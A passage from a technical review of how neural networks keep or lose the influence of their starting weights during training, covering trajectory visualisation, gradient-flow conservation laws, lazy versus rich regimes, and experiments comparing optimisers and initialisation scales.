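Momentum does not change the result for long walks, but a bowl-shaped loss does. Its pull towards the minimum eventually balances the noise, and the walk then stays at a fixed distance from the minimum. Two networks can then stay well apart in a bowl with a single minimum, even after all useful trace of their starting weights has gone. Suppose the noise in each step has length 1 and the pull removes 1% of the remaining distance. Each run settles about 7 from the minimum, in its own random direction,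 so two runs in the same bowl stay about 10 apart however long they train. The influence of their starting points shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step and falls below 0.01% of its original size within 1,000 steps.

If the bowl is steep in some directions and flat in others, the PCA plot comes to show mostly the flattest directions, where a starting value survives longest.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then looked at two trained models. One was a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The other was ResNet-50-v2, a deep image network with about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on the larger ImageNet collection. They recorded every step in three stretches of 1,500 steps, at the beginning, middle and end of training, and also sampled the whole run at wider intervals. For ResNet-50-v2, they first randomly projected the weights into 30,000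 dimensions to make PCA feasible.

The path of ResNet-50-v2 in the middle of training looked much like a random walk. The main difference was that the first principal component held more of the variance, especially at the end of training, as it would for a random walk with a steady drift. The linear model's path was closer to a random walk that is constantly pulled back toward one point. Training is clearly not a random walk, since the loss falls, but the smoothness of the plotted curve isn't evidence of that.

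### Thousands of networks on one surface

A much larger study in prediction space seems at first to support Breuel's idea of a common route. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) analysed 2,296 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks covered six architectures, three optimisers and several batch sizes, with and without weight decay, and up to ten random initialisations per configuration. About 70 snapshots per network gave 151,407 points to compare.

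Their measure was the Bhattacharyya distance, which compares the probabilities that two networks, $u$ and $v$, give to each class $c$ and averages over $N$ images:

$$d(u,v) = -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_c\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)} .$$

If one network gives an image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and another gives 0.8 and 0.2, the distance for that image is 0.01. If the second network gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the distance is 0.51.

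To turn the distances into a picture, they used a method related to multidimensional scaling that finds the main axes of the centred distance table. All the axes together reproduce every distance exactly, but separation along some of them reduces the distance between two points. The second axis of the CIFAR-10 picture is one of these. Some well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from the point that represents perfect answers, although the actual distance is below 0.2.

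Mao and colleagues mapped training paths in a space of 450,000 dimensions and found that three axes accounted for 76% of what they call explained stress, and 50 axes for 98%. They concluded that networks of very different kinds train along the same low-dimensional surface. Architecture influenced a network's path most, followed by the optimiser and batch size.

Unlike explained variance, explained stress squares the contribution of each axis before adding them up, so many small contributions together barely affect the score. In the example of 100 networks with fixed offsets, three axes would score 90% on explained stress while holding only 51% of the variance. Mao and colleagues also report a stricter score, which adds up the errors in the distances themselves. On the test images, ten axes reach 78% on explained stress but only 56% on the stricter score. The shared surface is real, but the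 picture leaves out much of what distinguishes one network from another.

To compare initialisations, the researchers measured "tube width", the distance between a network's predictions and the average predictions of networks that differ only in initialisation and have made the same progress towards the correct answers. The median was about 0.05 throughout training, while two different configurations were typically about 0.15 apart. For scale, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.905 on every image is 0.05 from perfect answers. Initialisation therefore had a fairly small but not negligible effect on predictions.

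On the test images, the tubes became slightly wider as training progressed, so the differences showed no sign of fading. This doesn't prove memory, because there were no pairs of runs with the same start and different data orders to compare. Tube width is best read as an upper limit on how much the starting weights influence predictions. It doesn't measure the weights themselves, and Mao and colleagues accept that different initialisations may lead to different final weights.

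Nearly all ordinary networks start close together in prediction space, because an untrained network gives every class about the same probability. To test whether this explained the common surface, Mao and colleagues first trained one type of network on random labels and then switched to the correct ones. Most of these networks came within 0.15 of the ordinary paths in about three epochs. They joined those paths at different places, often while still predicting some of the wrong labels. So even a bad start in prediction space has a limited effect on the later path, at least at a resolution of 0.15.

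### Comparing checkpoints directly

One way to avoid a projection is to show the comparisons themselves. Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, saved the weights at regular intervals and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of checkpoints:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i\cdot\theta_j}{\|\theta_i\|\,\|\theta_j\|} .$$

The value is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The values form a square grid, with an exact figure for each pair. The first row compares each checkpoint with the starting weights, so it directly measures one kind of memory in the weights.

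For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average over the grid was 0.764 with the standard recipe, 0.901 without momentum, 0.931 without weight decay and 0.979 without either. An average of exactly 1 would mean that the final weights were a scaled copy of the starting ones, but 0.979 doesn't show that the network kept much memory of its start. With 91 checkpoints, only about 2% of the cells involve the starting weights, so the average could be 0.978 even if those weights were at right angles to everything that came later. The evidence for memory is in the first row of the grid, which compares the starting weights with each later checkpoint.

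Singh and colleagues also report the angle between the starting and current weights for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from training. The angle was steadily smaller in larger models, up to 12 billion weights. They argue that this happens because stable training changes each weight in a very wide layer by much less than its typical starting size.

Similarity maps need a baseline too. For a random walk with steps of constant size, the displacements from the start after $s$ and $t$ steps, with $s < t$, have a cosine of $\sqrt{s/t}$. The cosine is 0.5 for steps 25 and 100, and it averages 2/3 over a long walk. This baseline applies to maps that measure movement from the starting weights, so 0.764 can't be compared with it directly. Singh and colleagues made the appropriate comparison and found that the ResNet-50 paths kept their direction more than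 a random walk would.

### What should come with a picture

The most useful addition to a plot is a few distances measured in the original space, in units readers can interpret, such as the percentage of test images on which two networks disagree. Authors should also report how much of the variance the plot captures and how much it would capture by chance. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), the first two components of one training path hold 92% of the variance. For comparison, the first two components of a long random walk would hold 76%.

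Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, made this comparison for small transformers, the type of network behind language models. A single component accounted for 68–83% of the variance in the paths of their attention weights. The low end is not far above the 61% expected from an ideal random walk, so the percentage alone would be weak evidence. But Xu also ran a random-walk baseline, and the results were 5 to 20 standard deviations above it.

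A good baseline should have the same step sizes as the real path, because training usually takes larger steps early on. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) builds random paths by shuffling the lengths of the actual steps and giving each one a random direction. Its paths are those of optimised inputs to language models, not network weights, but the method carries over. For a model with 135 million weights, the real paths needed 13.1 components to reach 99% of the variance and the random paths needed 14.7, so most of the apparent simplicity came from adding up steps. For a model with 8 billion weights, the real paths needed more components than the random paths, 82.8 against 51.3.

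A bend in a plotted path needs separate evidence that it reflects a real change in training. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues plotted the predictions of 24 small transformers together. Some paths bent towards a general solution before turning to one specialised for the training tasks. The plot captured only 27.5% of the variance, and the researchers warn that such bends can be Lissajous artefacts. They treated these turning points as real because the error on new tasks fell and then rose again at the matching times. The picture also changed noticeably when they spaced the checkpoints evenly instead of taking more of them early in training.

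Even a severe reduction can answer a narrow question. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) reduces each snapshot to a single number and can still detect when training becomes chaotic, meaning that nearby paths separate exponentially fast. But this does not show whether the starting weights determine where the paths end up.

When a plot is used to look for memory of the starting weights, the choice of runs matters more than the choice of projection. Carroll and colleagues trained all 24 of their transformers from the same starting weights but on different tasks. That suited a study of tasks, but it can't show the effect of a different start. To show that effect, a plot needs several runs from each of several starts, with different data orders, all in the same projection.

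## Why can the starting point survive training?

Slow directions can explain why Breuel's two networks were still apart after 500 epochs, but a slow direction eventually loses its starting value. Other traces of the start remain however long training runs. Proofs of this mostly concern gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent that takes infinitely small steps and uses the whole training set for each one. Under gradient flow, certain combinations of a network's weights keep their exact starting values. A very wide network can also keep part of the function it computed before training.

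### Two weights in a row

The two-weight network of the first section added its weighted inputs. Successive layers multiply, and the smallest network that does this has one input, one hidden unit without a ReLU, and one output:

$$y = a\,b\,x .$$

Let the only training example be the input 1 with target 1, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Write $r = ab-1$ for the error. The gradient is $rb$ for the weight $a$ and $ra$ for the weight $b$, so under gradient flow

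$$\frac{da}{dt} = -rb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = -ra .$$

By the chain rule, $a^2$ changes at the rate $2a\cdot(-rb) = -2rab$, and $b^2$ changes at the rate $2b\cdot(-ra) = -2rab$. The rates are equal, so $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. Das and colleagues use this network as their minimal model of initialisation memory.

Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ fits the data, and the starting value of $a^2-b^2$ determines which of these points training reaches. A start at (0.5, 0.5) has $a^2-b^2 = 0$ and ends at (1, 1). A start at (2, −0.5) has $a^2-b^2 = 3.75$ and ends at (2, 0.5), where 4 − 0.25 is also 3.75. Both trained networks compute $y = x$, so only their weights, not their predictions, retain a memory of the start.

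The law comes from a symmetry. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the gradient has no component along it. *Noether* (2021) derives conserved quantities for ReLU networks in this way. Training can also preserve information that these quantities miss. A start at (−0.5, −0.5) also has $a^2-b^2=0$, but it ends at (−1, −1) because the sign of $a+b$ never changes.

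### Layers with many units

A ReLU lets positive factors pass straight through, so the same trade works at every hidden unit. Multiply its incoming weights by a positive number, divide its outgoing weights by that number, and the network computes the same function. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved that gradient flow therefore keeps

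$$\sum (\text{incoming weights})^2 - \sum (\text{outgoing weights})^2$$

constant for each unit. The proof follows the calculation for $a$ and $b$, with the chain rule giving both sums the same rate of change.

A stronger law holds for two consecutive linear layers. If $W_1$ holds the incoming weights and $W_2$ the outgoing ones, the entire matrix $W_1W_1^{\top}-W_2^{\top}W_2$ stays constant, and its diagonal entries are the differences for single units. Arora, Cohen and Hazan had already proved this for fully linear networks, as Du and colleagues acknowledge.

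For example, a ReLU network for MNIST with one layer of 512 hidden units has 406,528 weights, excluding biases, and 512 conserved differences. Under He initialisation, each difference starts near 2 and varies by about 0.1 from unit to unit. The average reflects the initialisation scale, while the 512 deviations from it depend on the individual random draw. Idealised training would preserve those deviations as a seed fingerprint even if it changed every weight.

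Du and colleagues also checked the law with ordinary gradient descent on a three-layer ReLU network. In one run, every starting weight had the same variance. Because the layers differ in size, their sums of squared weights started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps, the sums were 55.5, 45.65 and 45.46. The difference between the first two layers' sums roughly survived, going from about 9 to 9.9. But the first layer's sum was now only 1.2 times the second's, down from ten times, so someone looking at the trained weights could easily have thought the layers were balanced.

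*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that linear and ReLU networks have no independent conservation laws beyond those commonly reported. These laws cover only quantities that stay constant for every starting point and every training set. A particular training set may also preserve other quantities, such as the weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, extended the theory to the building blocks of modern networks. Many of these blocks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. They proved that a skip connection does not change the block's laws. They also found all the laws for a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates positions in a text to each other. Two of its weight matrices, the query and key matrices, affect the output only through their product,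 so they behave like two consecutive linear layers.

They also analyze the last layer of a classifier, where one law is easy to check. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the gradient at the outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient adds up to 0 over the classes. The sum of the outgoing weights of each unit in the last hidden layer therefore keeps its starting value. This holds for any step size and any choice of batches, as with $w_1-w_2$ in the first section.

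### When the balance between layers changes the predictions

In the network $y=abx$, the training example fixes the product $ab$, so the conserved difference cannot affect the output. The difference can affect the output when a network has more inputs than training examples. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact solution for a linear network with one hidden unit and several inputs, $f(x) = a\,(w\cdot x)$. If both layers have the same learning rate, the conserved quantity is $a^2-\|w\|^2$. If the rates differ, each squared term is multiplied by the other layer's rate.

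The training example is again the input (1, 1) with target 2, as in the first section. The three starts below all compute $3x_1$ and differ only in how they divide the factor of 3 between the layers.

| Starting $a$ | Starting $w$ | $a^2-\lVert w\rVert^2$ | Function after training | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.3, 0) | 99.91 | $2.50x_1-0.50x_2$ | 2.50 |
| 1.732 | (1.732, 0) | 0 | $2.33x_1-0.33x_2$ | 2.33 |
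| 0.3 | (10, 0) | −99.91 | $2.00x_1$ | 2.00 |

All three fit the example, but their outputs for the input (1, 0) differ because they started with different balances between the layers. When $a$ starts at 10, a tiny change in $w$ corrects the output, so $a$ hardly moves and the network trains like linear regression. It ends with the same function as the two-weight network that started at (3, 0). When $a$ starts at 0.3, nearly all the correction comes from reducing $a$ to 0.2.

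### The lazy regime

Very wide networks can train much like the one with $a=10$. They have so many weights that a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data, and over such short distances the output depends on the weights almost linearly:

$$f(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training, $\theta_0$ is the starting weights, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ is the gradient of the output for $x$ with respect to the weights, evaluated at $\theta_0$. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when the network stays close to this linear version throughout training.

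A step on a training example $x_i$ moves the weights along $\nabla f_0(x_i)$. The effect on the output for some other input $x$ is proportional to

$$K(x,x_i) = \nabla f_0(x)\cdot\nabla f_0(x_i).$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named this function in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, $K$ approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. The fixed function depends on the depth, the nonlinear function at each unit and the initialisation scale, but not on the particular random starting weights drawn.

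The trained network then follows from a short calculation. Every step moves the weights along gradients of training examples, so the total movement is a combination $\sum_i c_i\nabla f_0(x_i)$, and the output becomes $f(x) = f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,c$, where $X$ stands for all the training inputs. When the network fits the targets $Y$, we have $f_0(X)+K(X,X)\,c = Y$. Solving for $c$ and substituting gives

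$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The two-weight network from the first section is exactly linear in its weights, so the formula should apply to it, with $K(x,x') = x\cdot x'$. For the input (1, 0), the formula gives $3+1\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(2-3) = 2.5$ when training starts at (3, 0) and 1 when it starts at (0, 0), matching the outputs found earlier.

Sorting the terms separates the part that depends on the draw:

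$$f(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}Y + \Big[f_0(x)-K(x,X)K(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

In an infinitely wide network, the first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is what remains of the starting function $f_0$. It is zero at the training inputs, where all seeds must agree. At other inputs, training removes the part of $f_0$ that can be predicted from its values on the training set and leaves the rest. The trained network still outputs roughly $f_0(x)$ for an input $x$ whose kernel with every training example is close to zero.

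Jacot and colleagues tested this by training networks on four points from a circle, with ten initialisations at each of two widths. The trained functions varied between initialisations about as much as the theory predicts, even with only 50 units per layer.

### Starting from the zero function

If $f_0$ is zero everywhere, the bracket disappears, and this can happen even when the starting weights are not zero. Chizat and colleagues describe a paired start in which every hidden unit has a twin with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so their outputs cancel. Chizat and colleagues also subtract the network's starting output from its current output, which works for any architecture.

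In the infinitely wide limit, two networks with this kind of start learn exactly the same function, whatever their seeds, so their predictions show no trace of the random starting weights. But their weights have barely moved, so almost all of the initialisation can still be recovered from them. In a network of finite width, $K$ varies somewhat with the random starting weights, so the predictions would still differ a little.

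### How the starting scale selects the regime

Width is one route to lazy training, and a large starting scale is another. For squared error, Chizat and colleagues show that training is lazy when

$$\kappa = \text{starting error}\times\frac{\text{size of the second derivative of the output}}{(\text{size of its gradient})^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. A small $\kappa$ means that the network can correct its error before its gradients have changed noticeably. For $y=abx$ with the input 1 and target 1, it equals $|ab-1|/(a^2+b^2)$. At (10, 0) this is 0.01, and training is lazy, ending at about (10.0005, 0.1). At (0.1, 0.1) it is about 50, and both weights have to grow tenfold.

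In a larger network, weights that travel far can change what the hidden units respond to, which researchers call learning features or the rich regime. How far they travel also affects which of many perfect solutions the network finds. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved this for a model that is linear in its inputs but has squared weights:

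$$f(x)=\sum_i (u_i^2-v_i^2)\,x_i .$$

The effective weight on each input is $\beta_i = u_i^2-v_i^2$. All the weights $u_i$ and $v_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so $f_0$ is zero. For large $\alpha$, gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared $\beta_i$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it finds the one with the smallest sum of $|\beta_i|$, which tends to use few inputs.

Suppose the only example is the input (1, 2) with target 2. The formula in their proof then gives these endpoints:

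| Starting value $\alpha$ | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Every row fits the example exactly. The rows differ because each weight grows in proportion to its current size, and the growth rate is twice as high for the second input. Weights that start small have to grow a long way, so the second input gets far ahead before the error is gone, while weights that start large need to change only slightly, so no input gets far ahead. This kind of memory remains even when networks start from the zero function, as all four did here.

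The individual starting values also matter, but only at larger scales. If the weights start at different sizes, the large-scale solution relies more on inputs whose weights started large. Woodworth and colleagues proved that this effect vanishes in the limit of small $\alpha$, so with a small enough start, this model's predictions no longer depend on the individual values. Getting close to that limit may require an exponentially small $\alpha$, but a moderately small value is enough in versions of the model with three or more layers.

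Their table-completion experiment shows this memory when the starting weights are large. They trained the product of two matrices to match 60 of the 100 entries in a 10 × 10 table, whose simple structure made the other 40 predictable. Training recovered the missing entries when the starting weights were small, but with large starting weights, the product's values for those 40 entries stayed at the random values they had before training. The switch between these outcomes came when $\alpha^2k$ was about 1, where $\alpha$ is the typical size of the matrices' starting entries and $k$ is their width, so widening the model also made it lazier.

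The scale of the starting weights also affects accuracy. Woodworth and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, starting from weights at many different scales, and every run fitted all the training images. Test error was about 1.4% at up to twice the standard He scale and about 2.4% at 50 times that scale or more. A network whose hidden layer was frozen at its random starting values got 2.7%, so very large starting weights removed most of the benefit of training the hidden layer.

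Whether a network is lazy depends on the balance between its layers as well as its overall scale. Kunin and colleagues showed that a network with a small overall scale can still be lazy if its layers are badly unbalanced. Fast feature learning needs balanced layers in linear networks, but in ReLU networks it can be faster still when an imbalance makes the earlier layer learn more quickly. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) solves larger two-layer linear networks and also finds that the relative scale of the layers controls the transition between lazy and rich learning, although its solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a special form of initialisation.

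### Which assumptions real training breaks

Finite width is the most serious problem for the lazy theory. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* found that the tangent kernel of ordinary image networks changed rapidly during the first few epochs. Linearising a network after three or four epochs, instead of at the start, cut the error to a third or less. Chizat and colleagues forced a widened VGG-11, a standard image network, into the lazy regime on CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 89.7% with ordinary training. The lazy version reached only 61% accuracy on the training images, so it never reached the perfect fit that the formula assumes. Both results make it unlikely that successful image networks keep $f_0$ in the way the formula describes.

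The conserved quantities need no particular width, but most of them need infinitely small steps. For $y=abx$, one step at learning rate $\eta$ has an exact effect:

$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, leaving only a term proportional to $\eta^2$. If the weights start at (2, −0.5) and the learning rate is 0.1, the difference falls from 3.75 to about 3.51, and training ends near (1.94, 0.51) instead of (2, 0.5). The difference then stops shrinking, because $r$ is zero when the fit is perfect. Marcotte and colleagues proved a more general version for SGD, with an error bound proportional to the square of the step size.

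Batch noise can keep erasing the memory of the starting weights. If the examples contradict each other slightly, no weights make $r$ zero for every batch, so each step continues to shrink $a^2-b^2$ after the average error has settled. Noise affects the lazy formula less. In an exactly linear model that can fit all its data, batches only change the order in which the weights move along the training gradients, and stable training ends at the same point regardless of how the data is batched.

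Weight decay affects both mechanisms. In the limit of small steps, it multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ at each step. Marcotte and colleagues proved that gradient flow with weight decay still obeys a conservation law once we scale the weights back up to undo the total decay. In a lazy network, decay gradually pulls the weights away from their starting values until the linear approximation no longer holds.

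Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight separately, so their updates are no longer combinations of the training gradients, and the symmetry argument fails. Das and colleagues proved that in the $a,b$ network such scaling changes $a^2-b^2$ in proportion to $\eta$ rather than $\eta^2$. The network can still retain information about its start, because Marcotte and colleagues found that $|a|-|b|$ stays constant instead under sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam. But this single-unit network was a special case, and they found no conserved quantity in their calculations for larger two-layer linear networks.

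## Which training settings erase the influence of the starting weights?

Finite steps, batch noise, weight decay and adaptive optimisers all break the conservation laws of idealised training. Das and colleagues trained 6,250 image networks to find out how fast this happens in practice. Changing the initialisation scale changed test accuracy by more than 26 percentage points with some training recipes and made no measurable difference with others.

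### Twenty-five scales and five optimisers

The main experiment trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network with 6.6 million weights, on CIFAR-10. A unit with $n$ inputs started with weights of typical size $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$, and the scale $\sigma_w$ ran from 0.1 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1. He initialisation corresponds to a scale of 1.41, so the scales tested ran from about a fourteenth of the He value to 1.8 times it. Das and colleagues combined each scale with five optimisers and five batch sizes (16, 32, 64, 128 and 256), and ran every combination with 10 seeds.

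The optimisers were plain SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) and Muon, which reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. For each optimiser and batch size, the measure of memory is

$$\text{spread} = \max_{\sigma_w}\,\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma_w)\;-\;\min_{\sigma_w}\,\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma_w),$$

where $\overline{\text{acc}}(\sigma_w)$ is the average test accuracy at one scale. The tested network is not always the one from the last epoch. Das and colleagues held back 10,000 images as a validation set and tested each run as it stood when its loss on those images was lowest.

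Every run in this grid lasted 300 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell to a hundredth of that along a cosine curve. That starting rate is very low for SGD, and the SGD runs also had no weight decay. Das and colleagues chose these settings to bring SGD close to gradient flow, where theory predicts the most memory.

### Networks can fit the data and keep the scale

At batch size 128, plain SGD reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every scale, but its test accuracy fell steeply as the starting weights got larger. Five of the 25 scales show the pattern:

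| Training recipe | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, rate 0.001, no decay | 85.0% | 72.7% | 67.5% | 62.0% | 58.6% |
| Adam, rate 0.001, no decay | 86.9% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 86.1% | 84.5% |
| SGD, rate 0.01, decay 0.01 | 88.6% | 88.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |

Over the whole grid, the spread was 26.5 points for slow SGD, 4.3 for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. Adam's spread was about as small as AdamW's and Muon's even though only those two used weight decay, so weight decay is not the reason for the small spreads. Momentum cut SGD's spread from 22.8 to 10.9 points at batch size 16 but barely reduced it at 128.

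The size of the spread depends on the range of scales tested. Nearly half of SGD's loss of accuracy occurs between scales of 0.1 and 0.5, and accuracy differs by only about 9 points between 1.0 and 2.5. Testing only scales near the usual one would have found much less memory of the starting weights.

The choice of test epoch matters less. After all 300 epochs, SGD's validation accuracy was 85.6% at the smallest scale and 61.2% at the largest, compared with 88.5% and 86.3% for Adam.

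Some of the smaller spreads may be due to chance. With Adam at batch size 16, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between seeds. That variation alone would produce a spread of about 1.7 points over 25 scales, so the measured spread of 1.6 is not evidence of memory. Networks trained with Adam at batch size 128 probably did retain some memory, because their accuracy was clearly lower at the largest scale and varied by only 0.5 points between seeds.

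Trained weights showed the same contrast between optimisers. Under slow SGD, larger starting weights led to larger trained weights, whereas Adam, AdamW and Muon brought the weights to the same range of overall size from every start.

Slow SGD did not erase the influence of the starting weights even with longer training. Das and colleagues ran it for 5,000 epochs at five scales, without lowering the learning rate. At batch size 16, the spread was 21.9 points, compared with 22.8 after 300 epochs. At batch size 128, it stayed at about 26 points. These runs used a single seed, but other SGD runs at the same scale differed by less than a point, so another seed would hardly change the result.

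### What made SGD forget

A higher learning rate and weight decay each reduced the spread, and together they almost removed it. The table gives the spread in percentage points for plain SGD after 300 epochs. Most entries come from one seed per scale, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

| Batch size | Learning rate | No decay | Decay 0.001 | Decay 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.001 | 22.8 | 16.0 | 6.6 |
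| 16 | 0.01 | 9.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 21.1 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 23.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Weight decay had little effect at batch size 128 and the lowest learning rate. Even with a decay of 0.01, 18.5 points remained, because each step shrinks the weights in proportion to the decay times the learning rate. At the highest learning rate, networks trained using SGD without decay lost most of their memory of the starting weights, but they also trained less well. At batch size 16, their training accuracy was only 90.8%, so unstable training may account for some of the remaining 4.5 points.

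Data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images, also reduced the influence of the starting weights under slow SGD. It cut the spread from 22.8 to 8.3 points at batch size 16 and from 26.5 to 18.9 at batch size 128. With augmentation, however, the networks with the largest starting weights no longer fitted their training data, reaching only 76% training accuracy at batch size 128. Unfinished training therefore accounts for much of the remaining spread.

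Depth changed how the networks failed more than it changed the spread. At batch size 128, slow SGD had a spread of 26.5 points with ResNet-9, 24.2 with ResNet-56 and 20.4 with ResNet-110. From the largest starting weights, ResNet-9 fitted the training images but generalised badly, while ResNet-56 reached only 61% training accuracy. Das and colleagues list greater depth as one factor that increases memory, but these spreads do not support that. The networks also differ in more than depth, since ResNet-56 has fewer than a seventh as many weights as ResNet-9 and pools its features differently.

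### A spread of 0.0 points

Das and colleagues also tried a standard tuned recipe, which used SGD for 200 epochs with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and augmentation. At batch size 128, it reached 94.2% test accuracy from both the smallest and the largest starting scale.

This comparison used only the two extreme scales, so it could have missed a dip between them, though nothing in the other experiments suggests one. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, so a real difference of even 0.2 points would probably have been visible. At batch size 16 the same recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered. Das and colleagues attribute this to the large steps and suggest raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

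The seed may still have left a trace despite this result, because the measure averages over the individual starting values. Two networks with 94.2% accuracy could disagree on as many as 1,160 of the 10,000 test images, and it could still be possible to identify their seeds from their weights.

A large spread also doesn't show that the individual starting values matter. Slow SGD at batch size 128 had the strongest memory of scale in the grid, yet at the five scales in the table its accuracy varied by only 0.3 to 0.7 points between seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the batch order. The scale of the starting weights therefore affected accuracy far more than their individual values did.

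All layers changed scale together in these experiments, so the experiments could not detect memory of the initial balance between layers. In the small networks of the previous section, that balance controls whether learning is lazy or rich.

### Why large starting weights slow SGD down

ResNet-9 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard spread over the current batch. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 25 therefore leaves its normalised output almost unchanged, but makes the gradient 25 times smaller. Because the weights are also 25 times larger, one SGD step rotates the weight vector by an angle 625 times smaller.

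The largest and smallest scales in the grid differ by this factor of 25, so a network that starts at 2.5 begins training as if its learning rate were 625 times lower than that of one that starts at 0.1. Das and colleagues describe this effect as close to their own explanation, and it fits the results well. Large starting weights push SGD towards the lazy regime, in which a network can fit its training images without learning features that work on new images.

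Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so smaller gradients do not mean smaller steps. The same change of scale reduces the angle of an Adam step by a factor of about 25 instead of 625.

Normalisation also makes gradient flow conserve the length of each unit's weight vector. Rescaling the vector doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is at right angles to it. But a training step of finite size in that direction makes the vector slightly longer. Short vectors have large gradients and grow quickly, while long ones hardly grow, so lengths from different starts gradually become more alike. At a learning rate of 0.001, long vectors grow too slowly for the change to matter much.

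### Three clocks for forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is a poor measure of how much a network has forgotten. They propose three sums, which they call clocks, taken over all training steps $k$:

$$T_{\text{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_k\eta_k^2,\qquad T_{\text{decay}}=\lambda\sum_k\eta_k,\qquad T_{\text{adaptive}}=\sum_k\eta_k .$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. Each clock comes from a different way of breaking a conservation law, and the network $y=abx$ is enough to derive all three. Gradient flow keeps $D=a^2-b^2$ constant in that network. (The weight $b$ in $D$ is not the batch size, which the next formulas write as $B$.)

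As the previous section showed, one SGD step multiplies $D$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the error on the current batch and the input is always 1. If the targets vary from one example to the next, $r^2$ still averages $v/B$ once the network fits the average target. Here $v$ is the variance of the targets, and $B$ divides it because the average over a larger batch is less noisy. Many such steps give, approximately,

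$$D_{\text{end}}\approx D_{\text{start}}\exp\Big(-\frac{v}{B}\sum_k\eta_k^2\Big).$$

The exponent is the first clock multiplied by the amount of noise in the data.

Weight decay multiplies $D$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2$ at each step. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about $\exp(-2\lambda\sum_k\eta_k)$, whose exponent contains the second clock.

An adaptive optimiser may use different step sizes for the two weights. Suppose it multiplies the step for $a$ by $\alpha$ and the step for $b$ by $\beta$. The change in $D$ is then

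$$-2\eta\,r\,ab\,(\alpha-\beta)\;+\;\text{terms in }\eta^2 .$$

Plain SGD has $\alpha=\beta$, so the first term vanishes. When the factors are unequal, the term remains, and $D$ can change in proportion to $\eta$ at every step. For example, with $a=2.2$, $b=0.5$, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, a plain step changes $D$ by about 0.00000005. Doubling the step for $a$ alone changes $D$ by about 0.0002, nearly 5,000 times as much.

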